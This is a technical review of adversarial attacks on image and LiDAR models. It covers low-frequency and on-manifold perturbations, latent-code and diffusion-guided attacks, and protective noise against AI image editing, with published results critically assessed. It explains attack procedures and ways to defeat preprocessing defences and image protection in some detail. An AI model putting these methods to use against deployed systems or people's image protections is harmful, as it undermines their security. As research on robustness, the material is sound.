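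The NES attack estimates the gradient from the model's scores at many nearby random points. It gives a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ only in how they draw those points. The low-frequency version kept a quarter of the coefficients, so by the formula above it could reduce the number of queries by a factor of at most 2. It reduced them by a factor of 1.8 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%. This test was targeted, which partly explains why it took so many more queries.

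Brunner and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 network, allowing a typical change of about 13/255. Perlin noise helped more than either of their other two priors. One of these concentrated the changes where the current image differed most from the original, and the other used gradients from a substitute model. With all three priors combined, the attack succeeded on 85% of images.

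The robust models in the last two rows were the five leading entries in a 2018 competition on 64 × 64 pixel images. Most of the winning models used variants of adversarial training. Random guessing tries noise at a given distance and moves closer after each success, yet with Perlin noise it was good enough for a top-ten place among untargeted attacks.

Recent attacks still use low-frequency sampling. *GSBA^K* (2025) samples from 9,408 dimensions of a 224 × 224 colour image, and *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) optimises 2,352 coefficients. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) chooses a starting direction without queries, using the frequency statistics of the clean image.

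### Attacks on the ImageNet defences of 2017

Sharma and colleagues tested the preprocessors from the top four entries in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. These were designed to remove or disrupt perturbations before classification. One was a trained denoiser, one was a median filter, and the other two resized or transformed the image. They placed each in front of the same adversarially trained network and attacked it with MI-FGSM, with and without a frequency restriction. The perturbation budget was 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

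The defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended NasNet. Among perturbations built on the adversarially trained network alone, low-frequency ones succeeded much more often against the preprocessors than unrestricted ones. The low-frequency ones worked as well with the winning entry, the denoiser, in place as without it.

In untargeted attacks, low-frequency perturbations crafted on other networks also transferred better to the defended models. Targeted attacks failed to transfer with or without the restriction. Between undefended models, the restriction did not improve transfer. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly argues against concentrating on low frequencies, because ordinary training leaves models more sensitive to high-frequency changes.

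To check that these gains came from low frequencies and not just from a smaller search space, Sharma and colleagues compared four equal-sized sets of DCT coefficients, containing the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen frequencies. In 299 × 299 images, for example, each set kept 128 × 128 coefficients, or 18.3%. The lowest frequencies gave the best results in every setting, and the others generally did worse than no restriction. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave the same pattern as the low-frequency DCT.

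When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network, restricting perturbations to low frequencies raised the success rate of the untargeted attack after one step but not after ten. By ten steps, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, which left no room for improvement. This supports the view that low frequencies help attackers find a perturbation sooner rather than find a better one.

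Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training left these networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. They leave open whether robustness to such perturbations is harder to achieve or whether the attacks used in training rarely produced them.

On CIFAR-10, the restriction weakened the attack on the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. Unrestricted PGD succeeded on 54.6% of images, but the rate fell to 46.4% with a quarter of the coefficients and 26.5% with 1/64 of them. These rates seem to include the 12.9% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack, so the true decline is probably steeper in proportional terms.

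Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results to image size, since a 32 × 32 image has a much narrower range of frequencies. But the networks were also trained differently, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The results therefore do not show that current adversarially trained ImageNet models share the weakness found in 2019.

Low-frequency noise also gets past simple filters when the attacker can query the model. Guo and colleagues filtered the inputs to a ResNet-50 with either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour value. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, probably because the filters erased or scrambled its small random changes. The low-frequency version reduced the typical change to about 8/255 without any information about which filter was used.

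### Protective noise with a natural spectrum

In *BlurGuard*, Kim and colleagues try to make protective noise against AI editing harder to filter out by giving the protected image nearly the same power spectrum as the original. They divide the frequencies into bands and measure the mismatch as

max over b of |log(P_b(x′)/P_b(x))|,

where P_b is the average power in band b. A mismatch of 0.1 means that no band has changed by more than about 10%. The method works in three steps:

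1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. The test images had 4.7 regions on average.
2. Add random noise, blur it separately in each region and adjust the widths of the blurs to minimise the mismatch.
3. Fix these widths and optimise the noise to disrupt the editing model, with the mismatch as a penalty.

The noise disrupts the encoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to turn a photograph into a shorter code before editing. Kim and colleagues tested the noise on 80 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and compared it with four earlier protection methods (PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and SDS). They then tried to remove the noise with seven purifiers, including JPEG compression, upscaling and several diffusion models.

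They measured protection by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between edits of protected photographs and edits of unprotected ones. FID compares the features of two sets of images, so a higher value means the protection changed the edits more. The third column shows the result after applying the purifier that worked best against each method.

| Protection | FID before purification | FID after purification | Share kept |
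|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect partly because its effect before purification is by far the weakest of any method. Its lead after purification is only about 10%, and some of that could be chance because FID is unreliable for sets as small as 80 images. Purifiers also alter the image themselves, which adds to the scores in the third column. BlurGuard's FID rose to 149 after one of the diffusion purifiers.

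Results on other editing tasks were mixed. When the editor replaced everything in a photograph except a person's face, BlurGuard had a larger lead, scoring 162.9 to the best competitor's 133.8. When the editor trained the model to copy an artist's style, Mist did better, scoring 194.0 to BlurGuard's 181.9.

Blurring seems to matter more than the spectrum penalty for surviving purification. Removing the penalty in step 3 raised FID after purification from 107.9 to 114.0, but the protected images resembled the originals much less, with structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) falling from 0.93 to 0.69. Keeping the penalty but removing the blur lowered FID to 65.9. The penalty therefore mainly keeps the protected image close to the original, though it weakens the protection somewhat.

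The seven purifiers were existing methods, so these tests do not cover a purifier designed for smooth noise. An editor with a newer image model may not need a specially designed one. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removes protective noise with general-purpose models and a prompt as simple as "Denoise the image". *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that protective noise in general can also fail when the editor uses a different model from the one the owner planned for.

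### Blotches and colour shifts

A smooth perturbation can be easier to see than static of the same L∞ size. Opposite changes to neighbouring pixels partly cancel out at normal viewing distance, but changing a whole patch of sky in the same direction produces a blotch or a colour cast.

Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations keeping 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer were visible at 16/255, although the objects in the images remained recognisable. They judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at 32/255. Part of the low-frequency attack's advantage over the 2017 defences therefore came with more visible changes, a difference that the L∞ norm does not measure.

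Matching the power spectrum does not solve this problem, because the spectrum measures how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall. Randomly shifting the waves in a street photograph keeps the spectrum the same but turns the street into a cloudy pattern. A perturbation can likewise put a stain on a white wall while barely changing the spectrum.

BlurGuard's image-quality scores also vary with the task. On the 80 ImageNet photographs, its average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the other methods. On the face photographs, it was 0.11, compared with 0.06 for AdvDM, so BlurGuard changed those pictures more even though its noise has a more natural spectrum.

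## How much weaker is an attack that must stay on the data manifold?

On natural images, an attack restricted to an approximate data manifold has to move about four to six times as far as an unrestricted one to succeed. This is mainly because the manifold offers few directions to move in, rather than because the classifier is especially robust along them. On one set of synthetic images with an exact manifold, restricting the attack to the manifold reduced the loss of accuracy by more than 90%. But when the manifold has hundreds of dimensions, almost every point on it can be close to an error.

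### Three ways to represent the manifold

Researchers can only approximate the data manifold for photographs, but they can know it exactly for artificial data, because a program generates every example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces such a dataset, FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe these transformations, so an attacker who changes only those numbers, within the permitted ranges, always produces a valid image of the same letter.

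A flat approximation replaces the curved manifold near an image with a set of straight directions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, obtain these directions from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it:

1. Encode the image as a code of k numbers and decode it to get the reconstruction r.
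2. Increase the first number slightly, decode again and subtract r. The difference is a direction along the manifold.
3. Do the same for each of the other numbers. All combinations of the k directions form the flat approximation.

Xiao and colleagues use the leading eigenvectors described earlier, which give one flat set for each class instead of one for each image.

The third option is to count an image as on-manifold if a generative model can produce it. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to keep the label from changing.

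### Distances along and away from the manifold

Shamir and colleagues compared three versions of PGD with a Euclidean norm on networks without adversarial training. The on-manifold version projects each gradient onto the flat approximation of the manifold before taking a step. The off-manifold version subtracts that projection from the gradient and steps along the remainder. All three stop as soon as the network misclassifies the input.

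The table gives the average distance each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the distance the unrestricted attack needed. The last column gives the square-root law's prediction for an attack restricted to the same number of random directions.

| Images | Manifold dimensions | On-manifold attack | Off-manifold attack | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
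| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

The CIFAR-10 factor of 6.2 is probably too high. The on-manifold attack took steps of length 1.2, so it could overshoot the decision boundary by nearly that much, which is large relative to the average distance it recorded, 1.87. The autoencoders were also crude. Those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered only two classes each, and the average CIFAR-10 reconstruction lay 7.9 from its original, about 26 times as far as an unrestricted adversarial example.

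On ImageNet, the on-manifold perturbations were still too small to see. Their average length was 0.85, which changes a typical pixel value by about half a step on the 255-step scale. On MNIST the average was 3.68, close to the distance at which people begin to notice changes. Some of these perturbations added parts of the target digit, such as a loop at the top of a 7 to make a 9. Shamir and colleagues did not ask people to label the perturbed images, so the network's new label may sometimes have been correct.

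### What the ratios imply about the gradient

Under the first-order formula, these ratios imply that the manifold directions account for 7.5% of the gradient's squared length for MNIST, 2.6% for CIFAR-10 and 3.1% for ImageNet.

These shares also predict how much longer an attack must be if it is restricted to off-manifold directions. The predicted factor, 1/√(1 − share), is 1.04, 1.01 and 1.02, almost exactly what Shamir and colleagues measured. They also projected ordinary PGD perturbations onto the manifold. The full perturbations were 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long as their projections, again close to the distance ratios. On their own, the projections produced only 2 to 8% of the change in the logits.

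Ordinary perturbations therefore point almost entirely away from the manifold, but so does nearly any vector in a space with so many dimensions. On MNIST, the manifold has 2% of the dimensions but accounts for 7.5% of the gradient's squared length, so its directions are more useful to an attacker than random ones. On ImageNet, they are slightly more useful. They seem less useful only on CIFAR-10, where the long steps inflate the ratio.

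The FONTS results need the same caution. Stutz and colleagues projected ordinary adversarial examples onto the exact manifold and almost always got the original image back, so they concluded that the attack leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle. But with the typeface and letter fixed, the manifold has six dimensions and the image has 784. A random perturbation would on average have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, so it would also leave at nearly a right angle.

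*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Embeddings of attacked images had more energy in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. Ten principal components of the clean embeddings also reconstructed the attacked embeddings less accurately than the clean ones. The paper's proof that adversarial embeddings lie off the manifold assumes that they deviate from it, so the measurements are better evidence.

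*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of ordinary perturbations to their off-manifold part, and uses generative models and other tools to suppress it.

### Curves that cross themselves

On the SineNet dataset, restricting the attack to an exact manifold removed most of its effect. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 60 × 60 pixel images of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program turns a code of 1,200 numbers into the curve, and the attacker can backpropagate through that program to the code. Another program computes the correct label, so an attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the new curve.

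They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images and obtained the following accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the code, at the most effective of nine budgets | 94.8% |
| On the pixels, at an L2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |

The attack on the code reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points and the attack on the pixels by about 86, so restricting the attack to the code removed 95% of the damage. The gap is not explained by the two budgets measuring different things, because the pixel budget allows a typical change of less than one step on the 255-step scale, whereas the attack on the code could use budgets up to 4.8.

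Larger budgets did not help the attack on the code. They changed the correct label more often, and sometimes turned a difficult curve into an easy one. PGD pushes the network's prediction away from the original label even when that label is no longer correct. Searching only curves with the original label might find more errors.

Most of the network's ordinary mistakes were on hard cases, meaning curves whose codes were close to one with the opposite label. Kindermans and Staats estimated that 6% of ordinary curves lay within 0.01875 of such a code, compared with 53% of the misclassified ones. Errors found by attacking the code were also closer than usual to a true change of label, whereas the pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves.

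Training on images with random pixel noise widens the set of inputs the network learns to handle, and it raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. This defence becomes harder at higher resolution. With 120 × 120 pixels, accuracy was 88.5% when the attacker could make the same typical change per pixel. Under the attack on the code, accuracy was 98.6% even without noise in training.

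### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues explain the closeness of ordinary adversarial examples by how a decision boundary develops during training. In their dimpled manifold model, training has two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, the boundary quickly moves close to the whole image manifold.
2. In the dimpling phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other so that each training image falls on the correct side.

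If pictures of cats and dogs were printed on a sheet of paper floating in a room, a boundary within the sheet would have to wind between them. An easier boundary is a second sheet laid almost flat against the first and dented a little, so that it passes below the cats and above the dogs. A tiny push downwards then moves a cat across the boundary, even though the nearest dog picture is far away. The push is perpendicular to every natural change in the picture, so it looks like noise rather than part of a dog.

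As evidence for the two phases, Shamir and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 while it learned CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. In networks with two or three input values, they could plot the boundary and watch it approach the data and bend.

The model may also explain a result from 2019. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the wrong class the attacker had aimed for, yet the network classified many ordinary test images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance *a* below a cat image, and the attack moves the image down by 2*a*. A new network that learns the label "dog" for the moved image can place its boundary *a* above it, where the old boundary was, and it then labels the original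 image "cat".

The distance measurements support only part of this model. They confirm that the boundary is close and that most of the useful directions are off-manifold. Under the model, networks also develop especially steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, but the comparison with random directions shows little sign of this. The ratios would be nearly the same if there were many directions with similar gradients.

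*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) is consistent with that simpler picture. It measured the distance to the boundary in subspaces of increasing dimension and found little variation between axes.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It measured how far an input must move before a network recognises it as a truck. Photographs of other things had only slightly less far to move than random noise, and the two distances were correlated across models. If boundaries lie especially close to natural images, we might expect a larger difference. But an input can be much farther from one particular class than from the nearest boundary, so both findings can be true.

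### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues explain the direction of ordinary attacks without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. A well-trained network has a loss near zero at an image and at its natural neighbours. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient has no component along the manifold, so a gradient attack must leave the manifold to raise the loss. On natural images the loss varies slightly along the manifold, which explains the small on-manifold shares calculated above.

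Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image on the data manifold that the network misclassifies, although its most probable true label is still the original one. Such an image could turn up in a large enough test set, so they call these examples generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data.

Their experiments tested whether test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks rise and fall together. They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and attacked them through the exact manifold of FONTS or through generators for handwritten characters and clothing. Both measures fell with more training images. The relationship was clear for FONTS and handwriting but looser for clothing, where the generators were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed with the amount of training data.

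This explains why more data can protect a network from on-manifold attacks without protecting it from pixel attacks. We cannot infer from it how close the nearest on-manifold error is, because a rare error can still lie near many images.

### Two spheres with errors near almost every point

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows how near such errors can be. Its dataset, Adversarial Spheres, consists of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network must classify each point by the sphere it lies on.

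The on-manifold attack is PGD with a projection that rescales the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label cannot change.

After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet the attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

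Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a very low error rate can put errors this close. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it to only 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, a patch with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator and so comes close to most other points.

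The dimpled manifold model cannot explain these errors, because it relies on a huge number of directions perpendicular to the manifold. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one such direction. The model may still describe photographs, whose manifold probably has far fewer dimensions than the image space.

The spheres experiment supports the view that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, but it also shows that low test error does not rule out successful on-manifold attacks. The model made no errors on twenty million test points, even though there was an error near almost every point.

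Such errors are not inevitable. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. With one million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, but the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The number of dimensions also matters, as the attack found no errors in tests with 10 to 90 dimensions.

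The limit does not carry over directly to photographs or even to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average of 6.59 from a digit. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors an average of 1.3 away, so its error rate alone did not force it to be that vulnerable. Kindermans and Staats add that points on a sphere are not images, so it makes no sense to ask whether a change of 0.18 is imperceptible.

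### Attacks with equal numbers of directions

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, which appears to contradict Shamir and colleagues. But Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of directions, whereas on CIFAR-10 Shamir and colleagues gave the on-manifold attack 128 directions and the off-manifold attack the other 2,944.

One experiment restricted an L2 attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network to either the 500 directions in which the training images vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. The first attack reduced accuracy to 12% and the second to 22%, while unrestricted PGD reduced it to 5.27%. The high-variance directions were therefore more useful to the attacker than the low-variance ones, but restricting the attack to them still weakened it.

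The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, but in one sentence they give the lower figure for the least natural directions, which contradicts their conclusion. Both figures are also below the 73.22% they report under unrestricted PGD, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack was not fully optimised.

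### Training on on-manifold examples

On-manifold adversarial training can make a network more accurate on new data. For each training image, Stutz and colleagues searched the generator's codes for the most damaging variant and trained on the result. Accuracy rose substantially on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on handwriting and almost absent on clothing, where the generator was worse. Training on the most damaging shifts and rotations, which needs no generator, restored the gain and worked better than training on random ones.

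The same training did little for robustness to pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training improved that robustness but needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of a normally trained network. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn noise patterns that are not part of the data.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well each kind of training protects against the other kind of attack. The table shows the networks' accuracy without an attack, under PGD on the pixels, and under PGD on a generator's latent code.

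| Images and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, on pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, on generator attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, on pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, on generator attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
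| ImageNet, on pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, on generator attacks | 78.1% | 0.03% | 27.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Training against both gave protection against both, with accuracies under the two attacks of 95.7% and 96.0% on MNIST and 49.8% and 28.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy was 37.9% under the pixel attack and 20.5% under the generator attack.

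The table does not show which attack is stronger, because the two budgets have different units. Some errors may also come from the generator's imperfect copy of the image, before the attacker changes anything. Generator quality may explain why on-manifold training raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, as Stutz and colleagues would expect, but lowered it by about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

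Xiao and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why training on pixel attacks protects so little against generator attacks. Each class has a Gaussian distribution with variance λ in a given direction, and a constant L is larger when the attacker's budget is smaller. In a modified version of the training problem, adversarial training makes the learned variance larger than the true one by the factor

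½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + ¼).

The factor is 1.02 for a direction with Lλ = 100 and 2.6 for one with Lλ = 1. Training on pixel attacks therefore mainly makes the model less sensitive to changes in directions where natural images vary little, and hardly affects the directions that a generator uses. In the same model, training on generator attacks increases the variance in the main directions of the data. Xiao and colleagues saw both patterns in adversarial images built from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

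Shamir and colleagues make a similar prediction from the dimpled manifold model. They argue that adversarial training deepens the dents in the boundary, which moves it farther away in off-manifold directions but leaves it at about the same distance along the manifold.

On-manifold training has also helped a more recent network generalise. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trained a detector of AI-generated images on examples made by changing the random noise from which an image generator starts. The detector's average score across test sets rose from 79.19 to 94.63, a much larger gain than it got from training on pixel attacks (FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM). However, the on-manifold examples are also newly generated images, so some of their advantage over pixel attacks may come from the extra training data.

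## What do attacks that search a generative model gain and lose?

Attacks that search a generative model make smoother changes than most pixel attacks. These changes often fool models that the attacker has no access to, and they survive filters designed to remove static. But the attacker loses exact control over the size of the change and cannot be sure that the correct label stays the same. Four studies from 2026 report gains from these or closely related attacks. Only one of them compared the new attack with its competitors under the same cap on pixel changes, and that attack does not require the final image to come from a generator.

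### From an image to a code and back

Most of these attacks use an autoencoder, with an encoder E and a decoder G. The attacker works as follows:

1. Encode the original image x to get the starting code z₀ = E(x).
2. Decode the current code z and run the classifier on the image G(z).
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the code, working backwards through the classifier and the decoder.
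4. Change the code in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If the code or the image has drifted too far from the original, pull it back or penalise the drift. Then return to step 2.

The decoder acts twice in each round, like the smoothing filters described earlier. Let J be the matrix describing how each pixel responds to a small change in each number of the code. If g is the gradient with respect to the image, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, and a small step along it changes the image in the direction JJᵀg.

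Suppose one number in the code changes the brightness of a wall and another changes its texture. Suppose also that a unit change in the first alters the image ten times as much as a unit change in the second, and that the loss is equally sensitive to both alterations. The gradient step then changes the first number ten times as much as the second, so the brightness changes a hundred times as much as the texture. The search therefore favours image changes that need only a small change in the code. For decoders trained on photographs, these are often broad and smooth.

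Limiting the latent code doesn't limit how much the pixels change. Clipping the pixels limits that change, but the decoder usually can't produce the clipped image.

### Guidance and projection

An attacker can also intervene while a diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step. After some of the steps, the attacker nudges the partly denoised code in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The remaining steps can smooth out unnatural effects of the nudge, but they may also weaken the attack. The result is often a new scene, so there is no original image from which to measure and limit its distance.

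Alternatively, the attacker can keep the pixel attack and project its result onto the images that the generative model can produce. A looser version uses the generative model as a filter in front of the substitute model when computing the gradient. This favours changes that remain after filtering, but the final image is not filtered and may not lie near the data manifold.

### The Latent Transfer Attack

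*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) searches the codes of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A 256 × 256 image has 196,608 colour values, but its code has only 4,096 numbers. At each of 150 steps, the attack resizes and crops the decoded image in four random ways and averages the loss, so that success does not depend on how the target model prepares its input. Every ten steps, it slightly blurs the accumulated change in the code. It also penalises the part of each pixel change that exceeds 16/255.

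The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, with one of three convolutional networks as the substitute, and tested the attacks on up to nine models. The table shows the averages for attacks built on a ResNet-50. P2FA and BFA are recent pixel attacks that disrupt the substitute's internal features, and DiffAttack is an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model. The last column is calculated from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

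| Attack | Success on four other convolutional networks | Success on four transformers | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 19.7/255 |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 11.5/255 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 11.5/255 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 17.4/255 |

The latent attack had an advantage only on the transformers. On the convolutional networks, P2FA did slightly better with much smaller changes. With a VGG-16 as the substitute, the latent attack averaged 98.4% over all nine models, compared with 79.3% for its best competitor, but its typical pixel change rose to about 29/255.

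These changes exceed the stated budget, since the typical change is 19.7/255 and no pixel should change by more than 16/255. The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. It equals ten times the average excess, so exceeding the limit by an average of 5/255 adds a penalty of only about 0.2, while the classifier's loss can rise by several units. When Shaar and colleagues varied the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%.

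The same problem affects the tests against defences. After diffusion purification, the latent attack built on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 63.9% of images, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack and 29.4% for the best pixel attack. Larger changes are harder to remove, which probably explains part of the latent attack's lead over pixel attacks, but less of its lead over DiffAttack, whose changes were almost as large. However, DiffAttack also tries to keep the image looking like the original, and people found its images much harder to spot.

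### Does the decoder suppress changes specific to one model?

The usual explanation for better transfer is that pixel gradients contain fine patterns to which only the substitute model responds. A decoder suppresses many of these patterns, which leaves broader changes that other models also respond to. Shaar and colleagues confirmed that their perturbations had relatively more energy at low frequencies than those of the other attacks. They then removed parts of their attack to see what each contributed:

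| Version | Average success | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 12.8/255 |
| Search of the code | 96.8% | 25.9/255 |
| Search with random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 27.6/255 |
| Search with blurring of the code | 82.0% | 18.1/255 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 19.7/255 |

Blurring the code lowered the success rate by almost 15 percentage points, which suggests that smoothness didn't cause the transfer. But blurring also made the perturbation smaller, so the test doesn't settle the question. Shaar and colleagues call random resizing and cropping the main driver of transfer, although it added only 1.3 percentage points to the success rate of a search that already worked almost every time.

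In this table, versions that changed the image more also succeeded more often. The same happened when Shaar and colleagues ran the search for more steps. To isolate the effect of the decoder, they could compare their attack with a low-frequency pixel attack that makes equally large changes and uses the same resizing and cropping.

### A filter in front of the substitute model

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, from September 2026, offers a fairer test because every version of the attack obeys the same cap of 0.03 (about 8/255) on each pixel change. One of the method's two ideas is to put a filter in front of the substitute model. The paper calls this filter a projector onto the manifold, but by default it only shrinks the image to nine tenths of its size and enlarges it again.

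The other idea is to learn a better starting point. The attacker fine-tunes the substitute, makes three variants of it by adding small random changes to its weights, and spends three rounds looking for a starting perturbation that also works on the variants. An ordinary ten-step attack then starts from that perturbation, with the filter still in place.

The tests used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and twelve target models: six convolutional networks, three networks with a form of adversarial training, and three transformers. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the method raised the average success rate of 16 combinations of existing attacks from 22.5% to 39.3%, and the best combination reached 55.8%. It raised the success rate of plain PGD from 15.2% to 28.6%, compared with 21.0% for BETAK, an earlier method that also learns a starting point.

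Transfer to transformers remained difficult, and PGD's success rate on them rose only from 8.0% to 12.1%. The success rate of targeted attacks rose by a large factor but still never averaged more than 3%. These rates are not comparable with the latent attack's higher ones, because that attack made much larger changes and was tested on different models.

With PGD, the filter alone raised the success rate to 20.2% and the learned starting point alone raised it to 20.0%. The paper also combined the learned starting point with different filters:

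| Filter | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Learned denoiser (DnCNN) | 21.3% |
| Compact diffusion model (OFA-S) | 25.4% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 25.9% |
| Rounding to fewer levels | 28.6% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 28.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Smaller Stable Diffusion model (Tiny-SD) | 33.1% |

Every filter improved transfer under the same cap, which supports the claim that part of an ordinary perturbation works only on the substitute. The evidence that the data manifold matters is weaker. Rounding pixel values puts unnatural bands into smooth shading, yet it worked as well as resizing and better than the compact diffusion model. Perhaps any filter that disturbs exact pixel values stops the attacker from relying on them. The two Stable Diffusion filters worked best, by about four percentage points, so a good image model may help further, but the paper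 does not measure whether the filtered images are closer to the manifold.

### Guided LiDAR scans

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and a range image arranges these distances on a grid by viewing angle. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) generated range images that mislead segmentation networks, which label each pixel as road, car, building and so on.

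Their diffusion model starts from random noise and a map of the class intended for each pixel. The first 25 of its 50 steps are unguided so that the scene's layout can form. After each of the remaining steps, they compute the gradient of the segmentation loss, rescale it to length 1 and add s times the result to the code. For comparison, they generate a clean scan from the same noise and map without guidance.

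They measured realism by computing a Fréchet distance, like the one described earlier for images, between 1,024 generated scans and 1,024 real ones (lower means more alike). They measured damage as the relative fall in mean intersection over union (mIoU), a score for the overlap between predicted and intended regions. They used gradients from CENet to create the attacks and tested whether the attacks transferred to RangeNet++. SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation.

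| Attack | Distance from real scans | Fall on CENet | Fall on RangeNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106.9 | – | – |
| Guided, s = 6 | 108.6 | 46.8% | 40.1% |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 106.9 | 53.3% | 21.7% |
| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 107.8 | 91.6% | 60.0% |
| FGSM, budget 0.016 | 109.8 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Guided, s = 10 | 136.1 | 64.2% | 58.4% |
| SegPGD, budget 0.120 | 133.4 | 98.0% | 69.9% |

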